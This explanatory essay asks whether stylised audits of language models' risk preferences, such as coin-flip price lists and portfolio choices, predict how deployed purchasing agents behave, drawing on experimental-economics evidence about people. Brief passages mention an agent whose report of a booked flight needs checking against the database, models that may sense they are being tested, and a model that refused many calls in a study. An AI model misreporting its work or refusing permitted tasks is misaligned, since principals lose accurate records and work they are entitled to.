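# Do laboratory-style tests of AI preferences predict how AI agents behave in real markets?

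## Preferences, tests and deployed agents

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from text and write text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. An AI agent is such a model connected to software that can search catalogues, send messages and place orders. Some agents now buy, sell, negotiate and trade with other people's money. Developers and economists measure the preferences of the models inside these agents, such as how much risk they accept. They mostly use stylised audits, in which they give a model short, artificial choices, such as a sure sum or a gamble, and infer its preferences from the answers. These answers alone do not show how well the audits forecast what agents do in a market. Economists have long studied the same question in people, and have found that laboratory measures of risk attitude forecast behaviour outside the laboratory poorly.

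In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer wants a model to buy its spare parts. Its engineers first ask the model to choose between a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing and various sure amounts. The model chooses the coin flip when the sure amount is below 8 tokens and the sure amount when it is above 8. The manufacturer then connects the model to its ordering system, gives it a budget of $200,000 and instructs it to keep the factory supplied at a sensible cost. Two suppliers offer the same bearings. One offers a fixed discount of $8,500. The other offers a discount of either $20,000 or nothing, at roughly even odds, depending on whether a container clears customs this month. The second discount is roughly the same gamble as the coin flip, at $1,000 per token, so the model's switch point would be $8,000. If the test predicts the agent's behavior, the agent will take the fixed discount.

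### Stated, elicited, field-revealed and default preferences

The engineers could also have asked the model what it prefers. Suppose it replies that a large buyer should ignore small risks and choose the higher expected saving. That reply is its stated preference, meaning what a model says it values or would choose when asked directly. The switch at 8 tokens is an elicited preference, which testers infer from a model's choices or rankings in a stylised audit. It conflicts with the reply, because a chooser who cared only about the expected payoff would switch at 10. If the agent then orders from the supplier with the customs discount, the order is evidence of a field-revealed preference, which an observer infers from an agent's choices in its deployed task, where the outcome has consequences. In this example the purchase agrees with the reply but not with the audit, though other combinations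 are just as possible.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured how much models' choices in concrete scenarios differ from their general principles. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then described an autonomous car that could swerve. Between the general question and the scenario, the share of answers consistent with a given principle changed by an average of about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from early 2025. Gu and colleagues call the scenario choices "revealed" preferences, but in the vocabulary above they are elicited, because the choices have no real consequences.

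Inferring preferences from what agents do in real markets also requires care. The observer has to check what happened rather than rely on the agent's account. The AI developer Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the outcome to check is whether the database holds a reservation. A purchase also reflects the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. If the agent put the container's chance of clearing customs at 70%, even a fairly cautious buyer could reasonably have chosen that supplier. Testers therefore have to find out what odds the agent assumed in the market, whereas they set the odds themselves in the coin flip.

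The instruction to keep costs "sensible" leaves open how much expected saving the agent should give up for certainty. A model's default preference is the one it shows when its instructions leave such a gap. If the manufacturer had written "always take a guaranteed discount", the order would show little more than that the agent follows instructions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that such gaps are unavoidable, because a principal (the person or organisation for whom an agent acts) cannot specify preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision. They add that once many agents trade in the same market, the default affects how the whole market allocates resources. They also show that the default can be changed, by fine-tuning an open model (training it further towards a chosen objective) to set its risk attitude to preset targets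 with high precision.

### The certainty equivalent and the price list

The engineers' figure of 8 tokens is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds as good as a given gamble. Testers commonly find it with a multiple price list, a method the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury pioneered in 2002. The version used for certainty equivalents keeps the gamble fixed and changes the sure amount from one choice to the next. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had current models choose between the gamble of 20 tokens or nothing and each of eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15.

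| Sure amount | Chooser with a certainty equivalent of 8 | Risk-neutral chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | gamble | gamble |
| 8 | either | gamble |
| 9 | sure amount | gamble |
| 10 | sure amount | either |
| 11 to 15 | sure amount | sure amount |

The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, as a share of the expected value: (10 − 8) / 10, or 20%. A positive premium means risk aversion and zero means risk neutrality. A chooser who held out for 11 tokens would have a premium of −10% and count as risk seeking. (Mikaelson and colleagues report some premiums with the opposite sign, so that negative numbers mean aversion.)

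Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Mikaelson and colleagues repeated each choice 50 times in their stability tests. They fitted a curve to how often the model chose the sure amount, and took the certainty equivalent to be the amount at which that curve crosses one half. A model that always gambles when the sure amount is 9 and always takes the sure amount when it is 10 has a certainty equivalent of 9.5, which indicates risk neutrality on this list.

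The maximum premium, measured against expected value, also depends on the gamble. In a coin flip between 8.50 and 11.50, no sensible person would accept less than 8.50 for certain, so the premium cannot exceed 15%. In a flip between 0 and 20, it can reach 100%. A 10% premium therefore shows strong caution in the first gamble but only mild caution in the second, so a tester comparing premiums across gambles has to account for the spread of outcomes.

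A certainty equivalent of 8 tokens for a coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing could reflect a dislike of risk itself, or only that each extra token is worth a little less than the one before. If the value of x tokens is x to the power 0.76, 8 tokens are worth half as much as 20, so a chooser who simply averages values is indifferent between 8 tokens and the gamble. A chooser who values every token equally but subtracts a fifth of a gamble's standard deviation from its mean also arrives at 8, since 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8. The price list gives the same result for both, but a coin flip between 90 and 110 tokens would distinguish them. In place of that gamble, the first chooser would accept no less than about 99.9 tokens, while the second would accept 98.

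The same ambiguity arises if the manufacturer's agent turns down a cheap bulk lot of uncertain size. The agent may be avoiding risk, or more bearings may be of little use because the warehouse is nearly full. Economic models often represent risk attitude and the declining value of extra money with a single parameter, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate them. But if a model maximises the expected number of tokens, and nothing suggests that extra tokens become more valuable as it gains more, they do treat this as strong evidence of risk neutrality.

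### The model, its scaffold and its principal

The engineers tested a bare model, but the model that places the orders runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits (many developers call it a harness). The scaffold greatly affects results on tests of skill. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark under one scaffold and 55.4% under another.

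Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably benchmarks rank agents and their underlying models, using about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked, rather than from variation that could reorder them by accident. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models across scaffolds. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the ranking reliability of models by about 0.10 at most, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few scaffolds. These benchmarks measure success at tasks, so the results apply to preferences only by analogy.

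In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same conflicts between values in two formats, as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks in a simulated environment. The same model showed different priorities in the two formats. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since another AI model judged the agents' conduct, whereas multiple-choice answers need no judge. Their wider comparison, of 14 models and four scaffolds, does not depend on the multiple-choice format. It also showed that the scaffold shifted the agents' values, but the effect varied from model to model, so a manufacturer could not measure its scaffold's effect on one model and apply the same correction to the next.

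A model's measured risk aversion can also depend on whom it is choosing for. When Mikaelson and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 that the tokens were its own, its certainty equivalent was 9.10, a risk premium of 9%. When they asked it to decide for a human by estimating what that person would prefer, its certainty equivalent fell to 7.98, almost exactly the manufacturer's figure, and the premium rose to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 in both conditions. Claude's lower figure may reflect its picture of human caution more than its own attitude to risk, and that picture is arguably more relevant for a purchasing agent.

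What to measure depends on who will use the results. The manufacturer will deploy one particular combination of model, scaffold and instructions, so it wants to find any peculiarity of that combination. A developer comparing models across many customers has to treat the same peculiarity as noise.

### Harrison and List's ladder

Economists already have names for the experimental designs that fall between a coin-flip prompt and a real order. Glenn Harrison and John List distinguished four types of experiment in 2004. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, restates them using three conditions: whether the subjects come from the market of interest, whether they face that market's real choices, and whether they know they are being studied. Each type changes one more condition than the type before it. The last column below gives the equivalent of each type for the purchasing agent.

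| Rung | With people | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Students make artificial choices and know it is a study | The bare model answers coin-flip prompts |
| Artefactual field experiment | Farmers or professional bidders make the same artificial choices | The complete agent, with its scaffold and instructions, answers coin-flip prompts |
| Framed field experiment | People from the market handle real goods or wages, and know it is a study | The agent spends a real budget in a trial that its inputs identify as a trial |
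| Natural field experiment | People go about their business unaware of any study | The operator varies suppliers' terms at random during ordinary work, and nothing in the inputs marks a study |

List splits the gap between a laboratory result and the natural field result into four parts, due to the subjects, the environment, awareness and participation (people who volunteer for studies differ from those who decline). The parts can be large. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, usually 60 to 80% of laboratory subjects give something. When subjects had earned the money and stayed fully anonymous, fewer than 5% gave anything.

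The comparison with AI agents is inexact. Human subjects sign a consent form, so the experimenter knows who is aware of being studied. A model has only its inputs to go on, so it may miss a test or mistake real work for one. Its belief that it is being tested, whether right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. Models do not volunteer for experiments as people do, but refusals can remove data in a similar way. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so many calls, including every call in which it was to choose tokens for itself.

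Payoffs cause a further difficulty. For surveys, List adds a fourth switch, for whether the payoff is real or hypothetical. Laboratory subjects normally receive their winnings, but Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to persuade the models that anyone would deliver the tokens. Most stylised audits of this sort therefore sit below the bottom rung, next to opinion surveys. Simulated markets combine realistic choices with hypothetical payoffs and have no place on the original ladder. Nobody has settled what a real payoff to a model would be. In deployment, the consequences are real, but they fall on the principal.

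A natural field experiment is not always the best way to measure preferences. List defends laboratory experiments because the experimenter sets the options, with known odds and prizes, whereas researchers in the field have to assume what the chooser knew and wanted. Coin-flip prompts have the same advantage, but they isolate a choice from its surroundings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that preferences from isolated, one-shot decisions may differ from those that guide a model when others respond to its moves, as a supplier does in a negotiation. Even a flawless natural field experiment covers only the market in which it took place, so the manufacturer's results might not hold for a hospital.

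### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result forecasts behaviour in another setting, and people who ask about it may want different forecasts. A company choosing between models, for example, wants to know which is more cautious. Suppose three models show risk premiums of 20%, 10% and 0 in an audit, and 6%, 3% and 0 when they buy parts. The audit ranks the models correctly, although its figures for the two cautious models are more than three times too high. However, a test can rank models only if their results differ. When tokens for the models themselves were at stake, five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50, so this result cannot be used to predict which of those five would take more risk as a buyer.

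Forecasting the level of one model's behaviour is harder than forecasting how models rank. The manufacturer needs this forecast to estimate how much expected saving its agent will give up over a year. A scaffold that made every model equally more cautious would make the forecast wrong without changing the ranking. A change in stakes can also make the forecast wrong. Claude Opus 5 had a premium of roughly 5% on gambles with an expected value of $10 and roughly 15% when the expected value was $10 million.

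A supplier might care about neither of these and want to know which options one particular model will favour. An audit could show that the model ranks fast delivery above a low price, and a low price above a long warranty. The forecast succeeds if the agent's orders follow the same ranking, regardless of how other models behave. An audit may overestimate or underestimate the premium the agent will pay for speed and still identify the supplier that gets the order. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction by scoring how strongly an agent's conduct reflects a value separately from which of two conflicting values takes priority.

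## What laboratory risk measures predict about people

Economists usually check laboratory risk measures by testing whether people who take more risk than others in the lab also take more risk with their savings, health or work. Some studies found that people who chose cautiously in the lab smoke less or are less likely to be self-employed, while others used similar tests and found no such link. Most studies used only one test, so a failure to find a link could have been due to the choice of test. In *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) compared five tests against the same set of outcomes.

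### Five tests on a Dutch survey panel

Charness and colleagues recruited 1,122 people aged 18 to 92 from a representative Dutch survey panel. Each person took only one of the five tests, so that no test could influence the answers to another. The simplest test asks people for a stated preference, while the other four measure elicited preferences through choices that could earn people real money.

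| Test | What people did | People | Financial tasks it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | Rated themselves from 0 to 10, in general and in money matters | 250 | Portfolio, mortgage |
| Investment task | Put any part of €8 into a coin flip that returned 2.5 times the stake or nothing | 213 | Portfolio, mortgage |
| One gamble out of six | Picked a coin flip, from a sure €7 up to €0.50 or €17.50 | 241 | Portfolio, mortgage |
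| Holt and Laury's price list | Chose ten times between a safer and a riskier gamble as the odds changed | 203 | Portfolio, insurance |
| Two longer price lists | Picked a switching point on two lists of 14 choices, which also show how people distort probabilities | 215 | None |

The last column refers to three financial decisions that all participants then made in the same session. In the portfolio task, they divided €100 among three projects, and the riskier projects paid more on average. In the insurance task, they had a 10% chance of losing €10 and could buy partial cover at a poor price. In the mortgage task, they chose between a fixed interest rate of 7% and variable rates that started lower. In the table, a measure predicts a decision if the link between them was significant at the 5% level.

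Most of the tests predicted at least two of these decisions. For example, people who rated their willingness to take financial risks above 5 chose portfolios with an expected value €5.41 higher than other people's, on a scale from €60 to €100. The most elaborate test did worst, and even the better results were modest. Each test, together with age, sex and income, explained 2 to 11% of the variation in portfolios.

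The panel members had also answered survey questions about their lives, from which Charness and colleagues took six outcomes: how much they had saved, what percentage of their earnings was in risky investments, and whether they owned investment property, held financial insurance such as an annuity, were self-employed, or had chosen a voluntary deductible (the part of the bills that the patient pays) on their health insurance.

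None of the tests predicted any of the six. Charness and colleagues ran 36 regressions, each controlling for age, sex and income, and found no significant relationship, even at the lenient 10% level. Chance alone would have produced three or four false positives on average.

Each test had only 200 to 250 people, and fewer still answered the financial questions, so a weak link could have gone undetected. Charness and colleagues therefore converted the four paid tests to a common measure, an exponent like the 0.76 in the earlier token example, and pooled 872 people. Two links were now significant at the 10% level. Less cautious people were less likely to hold financial insurance, as expected, but also less likely to own investment property, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A rise of one standard deviation in the exponent, meaning less caution, went with savings 0.04 standard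 deviations lower and risky investments 0.03 lower, although less cautious people should hold more risky investments. In the portfolio task, the same rise went with an increase of about 0.17.

Charness and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting effects this small would take between 1,763 and 142,857 people, depending on the outcome. Their study therefore cannot show that the links are zero, but 95% confidence intervals based on its standard errors exclude a link stronger than about 0.13 for savings, and one stronger than about 0.07 in the expected direction for risky investments.

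Other studies of adults found less consistent links. Charness and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Galizzi, Machado and Miniaci that tested three risk measures on a representative British sample. None was related to smoking, eating junk food or saving regularly, but eating fruit and vegetables, having a private pension and heavy drinking were each related to one measure. In another study, the investment task predicted which farmers bought fertiliser but not which grew cash crops. With several tests and many outcomes, a few such links could arise by chance.

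### How much measurement error can explain

A person who takes the same test twice may answer differently, and this noise makes the correlation between test scores and behaviour look weaker than it is. Suppose a test score X is a lasting attitude T plus random error, and a record of behaviour Y is a lasting tendency U plus its own random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they do not change the covariance (the extent to which X and Y move together), so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). But they increase the standard deviations of X and Y, which lowers the correlation because it is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

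The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T. The standard deviation of T is therefore the standard deviation of X times the square root of that reliability, and the same goes for U and Y. Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation between attitude and behaviour is 0.4 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √0.30, or about 0.22. The test then appears to explain 5% of the variation in behaviour, although the underlying attitude explains 16%. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.55.

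Reliabilities in this range are realistic for a single risky choice. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, discuss a 2023 experiment in which people chose one of six gambles, practised with dice for 24 unpaid rounds and then chose again. The two choices correlated at 0.546. When Caferra and colleagues repeated the exercise with 97 economics students in Bari, the correlation was lower for tests with a single choice and higher for price lists. The practice may have changed what some people wanted, so these figures may understate the tests' reliability. If the reliability is 0.55, noise in the test alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to about 0.30.

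Noise of this kind weakens a correlation without removing it, so it cannot easily account for the Dutch results. The paid tests contained the same noise when Charness and colleagues compared them with the portfolio task and found a correlation of 0.17. For noise to explain the drop to 0.04 for savings, the savings figures would have to be about one-seventeenth as reliable as people's answers in the portfolio task. That seems unlikely, although the estimates are imprecise enough that a smaller difference in reliability might explain the drop. Correcting for noise, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, would raise the upper limit from 0.13 to roughly 0.24 for savings and from 0.07 to roughly 0.13 for risky investments.

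The formula also leaves out errors that push everyone's answers the same way, which distort forecasts of how much risk people will take but not of how they rank. The average results of the Dutch tests imply very different levels of caution. For a coin flip between €5 and €15, the implied risk premium is about 27% for the choice among six gambles, 8% for Holt and Laury's list and 6% for the investment task. In the six-gamble test, 43% of people took the sure €7, while about 4% took the riskless option in the study that introduced the test.

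Researchers can correct for random error by measuring the same thing more than once and using one measurement to adjust for the error in another. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv did this in 2019 with repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. After this correction, several well-known laboratory results changed substantially, and different measures of risk attitude agreed better than the raw correlations suggested. This strengthens the case that the tests measure something real, but it does not show that they predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Repeating a test is easy with AI models. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated each choice 50 times, which averages out most of the random variation in a model's answers to one wording but does not remove any effect of the wording itself.

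### Differences between domains

People may also be cautious about one thing and bold about another. In a 2012 study, Liran Einav and co-authors examined real decisions by employees of an American company, who chose levels of cover in five kinds of insurance and how to invest their retirement savings. An employee's choices in other kinds of insurance predicted their choice in a given kind better than detailed demographic data did, but were much less useful for predicting how risky their retirement investments were. The employees thus had some general attitude to risk, but it carried over better between similar decisions.

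Charness and colleagues doubt that differences between domains explain why their tests failed to predict outcomes. The tests and most of the outcomes involved money, and the question about financial risk predicted no more than the general question. If the tests applied only to a particular domain, one would also expect them to predict some outcome in that domain, but they predicted none of the outcomes studied.

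Another difficulty is that even a perfect measure of risk attitude could predict these six outcomes poorly. If one attitude to risk governed them all, people with more savings would hold fewer risky investments, and owners of investment property would buy less insurance. Both pairs are instead positively correlated, at 0.14 and 0.17. Self-employed people, who would be expected to take more risks, were also more likely to hold financial insurance. The four largest correlations among the outcomes all have the opposite sign from the one a shared risk attitude would produce. A likely reason is that wealthier people have more savings, investments and insurance, and that self-employed people have to arrange cover that an employer would otherwise provide.

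People's beliefs about the odds also affect these decisions, just as an agent's beliefs affect its purchases. Other people affect them too, because households decide together and take advice. Charness and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of American households consult financial professionals. The professionals' views would then shape investments that researchers attribute to the client's own taste for risk.

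### Prudence and temperance

A third possibility is that the standard tests measure the wrong aspect of risk. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, argue that much everyday behaviour depends on two further preferences, prudence and temperance. Economists call these higher-order risk preferences because they concern the shape of a gamble beyond its average and spread.

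Suppose a coin flip pays you 50 or 100 tokens, and you must attach a second flip, which adds or subtracts 20, to one of the two results. If you attach it to the 100, the four equally likely outcomes are 50, 50, 80 and 120. If you attach it to the 50, they are 30, 70, 100 and 100. A prudent person attaches the extra risk to the better result, where a loss hurts less. Both options have the same mean, 75, and the same standard deviation, so someone who looks only at those two measures would be indifferent between them, no matter how much they disliked risk.

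Temperance is a preference for keeping risks apart. Suppose you will have 100 tokens whether a coin lands heads or tails, but you must also accept two independent gambles, each with an even chance of adding or subtracting 20. You could take one gamble if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, so you always end with 80 or 120. Or you could take both if it lands heads and neither if it lands tails. You would then end with 100 three-quarters of the time, and with 60 and 140 one-eighth of the time each. The two arrangements again have the same average and variance. A temperate person chooses the first, which avoids the extremes.

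Under expected utility theory, people maximise the average of u(x), the value they place on outcome x. Risk aversion then means that the second derivative of u is negative, prudence that the third is positive, and temperance that the fourth is negative. Schneider and Sutter measure the strength of each preference by dividing its derivative by the first derivative, u′, and reversing the sign for risk aversion and temperance.

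They obtained these figures from ordinary certainty equivalents. In 2018, at four German schools, they had 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, make 18 choices on a tablet between a sure amount and a coin flip. The first flip paid 0 or 140 "taler", the experiment's currency, and later flips used the pupil's earlier answers as prizes. Suppose a pupil finds the first flip as good as a sure 60. Of the next two flips, one then pays 0 or 60 and the other pays 60 or 140. A pupil who values these at 24 and 98 gives up 6 taler of expected value on the lower flip but only 2 on the higher one, even though the higher one has the wider spread. Caution that falls in this way as amounts rise implies prudence.

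Six certainty equivalents and two fixed end points gave eight points on each pupil's value curve. Schneider and Sutter fitted a smooth curve through them and chose how much to smooth it by leaving out two of the elicited points at a time and checking how well the rest predicted them. An answer that doesn't fit a pupil's other answers therefore has less influence, which corrects for some of the measurement error.

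The pupils then answered questions about their behaviour, including smoking, drinking, phone use, saving, betting and planning. Schneider and Sutter combined the answers into 11 indices. The table shows the change in six of these indices, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each preference. The first column of figures uses a simple measure of risk aversion alone, as most earlier studies did. The other three columns use the fitted curves and include all three preferences together. Figures in bold are significant at the 10% level or better.

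| Behaviour | Risk aversion alone | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone addiction | −0.04 | −0.02 | **−0.16** | 0.02 |
| All addictive behaviour | −0.04 | 0.01 | **−0.15** | 0.00 |
| Saving | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.06** | **0.09** |
| Risky investment | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 | **−0.03** |
| Long-term prevention | **0.12** | **0.17** | 0.01 | **0.08** |
| Cautious planning | **0.06** | −0.06 | 0.03 | **0.17** |

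Risk aversion did not predict addictive behaviour or personal finance, so measuring it alone would have suggested that risk attitudes are unrelated to both. Prudence did predict addictive behaviour, even with a cruder measure that uses only three certainty equivalents and simple arithmetic. Risk aversion was still related to some outcomes, such as working for good grades to keep later options open, which counts as long-term prevention.

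The three preferences overlap a good deal. Risk aversion has a correlation of 0.56 with prudence and 0.87 with temperance. To separate them, Schneider and Sutter left the preference that theory singles out for each behaviour unchanged and removed the variation it explained from the other two. This adjustment could have credited prudence with an effect it shares with risk aversion. But risk aversion on its own showed almost no link to addictive behaviour, and results without the adjustment were very similar.

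These results support the argument that earlier studies measured too little, but the effects are small. A coefficient of 0.16 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in phone addiction. The pupils also reported their own behaviour in the same session as the test, and many had little experience of investing. There is less evidence on adults. In an earlier study of the Dutch panel, Charles Noussair, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that temperate people were more likely to have a savings account and less likely to carry unpaid credit card balances, but that risk aversion was unrelated to risky investments or loans.

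Schneider and Sutter also offer a reason why stated preferences sometimes predict behaviour better than elicited ones. Pupils' answers to a question about their general willingness to take risks predicted 6 of the 11 kinds of behaviour, while the simple measure of risk aversion predicted 4. The answers reflected prudence and, to a lesser extent, temperance as well as risk aversion. Once Schneider and Sutter accounted for prudence and temperance, the answers no longer predicted health-related behaviour. A general question apparently picks up several traits at once, while a coin flip isolates one. However, the same kind of question predicted none of the six outcomes in the Dutch panel.

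### Levitt and List against Camerer

The wider dispute over laboratory evidence has centred on generosity and fairness. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that laboratory games exaggerate how generous and fair people are. In their model, a person's satisfaction with an action is the sum of its effect on their wealth and how right or wrong it feels. The moral part depends on the stakes, social norms and how closely others are watching. People feel watched in a laboratory, so they should behave better there than elsewhere.

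Their leading evidence comes from List's experiments with sports card dealers. In a laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers then chose the quality of the card. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, even though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers with the same instructions to a card show, where the dealers did not know about the study. These dealers gave little extra quality for a higher offer unless a third party could verify the card's condition and the dealer could expect more business from the customer.

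Levitt and List add evidence on each of the other influences. In one dictator game, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not find out who had given what, though other experiments cast doubt on this result. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the total. In a laboratory study of donations, people who had never given to the charities before gave them 60% of their money. Levitt and List also note that people who volunteer for experiments may be unusually keen to cooperate.

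Their model applies less directly to risk. It predicts that when a choice has no moral side, such as one between a share fund and a bond fund, people simply maximise wealth, and being watched makes no difference. Moral scrutiny is therefore a poor explanation of the Dutch results. Stakes and context are still possible explanations, because people may bring different habits to a test with average earnings of €9 than to a decision about a pension.

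Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, defended laboratory experiments in a 2011 reply to Levitt and List. He argued that almost none of the features they criticise are essential to a laboratory, since experimenters can raise the stakes, recruit professionals and describe the task realistically. The one exception he conceded was that participants know they are being observed, because American research rules require it. He concluded that results generalise well when the laboratory closely matches the setting of interest.

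Camerer also re-analysed the sports-card data, as his opponents Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) describe in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. He focused on the part of the data where he thought the laboratory and market matched most closely, and applied different statistical tests. Some of the differences that List had reported became only marginally significant. He also noted that under some conditions dealers rewarded high offers more at the show than in the laboratory. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that he discarded much of the data and used tests that economists rarely use. In their view, dealers with a reputation to protect should reward high offers, so his second point fits List's explanation. Both sides accept that, for the same price, dealers supplied lower quality at the show than in the laboratory.

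Al-Ubaydli and List also disagree with Camerer about volunteers. They cite a study by Robert Slonim and co-authors, who tested nearly all of 892 economics students and then invited them to a separate laboratory experiment. Those who came had less income and more free time, and did voluntary work more often. Some of these groups were overrepresented by more than two to one. More risk-averse students preferred booking an appointment to dropping in, so a laboratory's recruitment method can affect how cautious its participants are. Camerer suggests paying people more to attend, making statistical corrections, and studying groups in which almost everyone takes part. Al-Ubaydli and List think these remedies would often fail.

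The two sides disagree less about what laboratory experiments can establish. Levitt and List accept that these experiments can show the direction in which a change of conditions moves behaviour, but they object to applying exact figures, such as the share of people who are generous, outside the laboratory. List now argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong. He cites an analysis of 86 studies in which results varied more with experimental design and statistical method than with the group of participants. Allowing for all these sources of variation roughly doubled the margins of error.

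Most of this debate concerns averages across groups. A laboratory experiment could correctly show that people give less when nobody is watching and still fail to identify who gives most. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether games of generosity, trust and cooperation predict how individuals behave elsewhere. They compared people's choices in the games with how the same people behaved when asked for help or donations in the field, and with their own reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained little of the behaviour in the field or the self-reported past behaviour.

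## How stylised audits measure a model's preferences, and how stable the answers are

Economists who test people see only what those people choose. With some AI models, researchers can also read the numbers that produce each choice, and they can repeat or reword a question as often as they like. This lets them check closely whether a model's answers form a consistent preference and whether that preference stays the same when the question changes.

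Buchanan and Foster estimated risk attitudes from these numbers. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and told the model to reply with only A or B. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

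### From scores to choices

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It first calculates a score for every candidate in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next word at random from them. If A and B are the only candidates, with scores u(A) and u(B), the formula is

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / [exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ)]

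The operator sets the temperature, τ. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability of A is 73% at τ = 1, the value Buchanan and Foster used, and 88% at τ = 0.5.

Economists describe human choices with the same formula. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Suppose the totals are u(A) + τε(A) and u(B) + τε(B), where the two ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The chooser takes A if

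ε(B) − ε(A) < [u(A) − u(B)]/τ

The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]/τ)). Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(u(A)/τ) gives the softmax formula. Buchanan and Foster prove the same result for the whole vocabulary. The economist Daniel McFadden used this kind of model in the 1970s to estimate people's hidden values from their choices. In an open-weight model, the scores take the place of those values, and researchers can read them directly.

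The match is purely mathematical and would hold even if the model gave portfolios meaningless scores, so Buchanan and Foster still had to test whether the scores vary consistently with return and risk.

### A choice between two portfolios

They assume that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ²

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The value is the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x. If β is zero, only the expected return matters, and a positive β means risk aversion. The gap between the two scores is assumed to equal κ times the gap in value, so κ measures how strongly the model's scores respond to that gap in value.

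For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster fitted a regression to the score gaps for up to 680 pairs of portfolios. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel any advantage from being listed first. The coefficient on the difference in μ gives κ, the coefficient on the difference in R gives −κβ, and dividing one by the other gives β. For the five proprietary models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

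Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 11% and 30%. R is then 36 + 100 = 136 for A and 121 + 900 = 1,021 for B. B's expected return is 5 points higher, but its R is 885 higher, so B is worth more than A only if β is below 5/885, or about 0.0056. The table applies the published estimates for three models to this pair.

| Model | β | κ | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing B |
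|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.00330 | 0.632 | 5.55 | 7.63 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.00787 | 0.249 | 4.93 | 2.96 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.00912 | 0.039 | 4.76 | 1.69 | 47% |

Llama is the most risk averse of the three, yet it picks the risky portfolio more often than Gemma does, because its scores barely respond to value. Counting only risky choices would therefore rank the two models' risk aversion in the wrong order. Separating β from κ avoids this mistake.

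All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). On the pair above, these estimates imply that eight models prefer B and four prefer A. Buchanan and Foster also checked the method on their fine-tuned models. They had trained one, a version of Llama 3.1 (8B), towards a β of 0.0045, and their estimate on new pairs was 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a known preference, at least when the prompt keeps the same format.

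### Which consistency tests the models passed

The estimates describe a preference only if the choices behind them are consistent. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers A or B and nothing else | 0.90 or more for eleven, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 (70B) |
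| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
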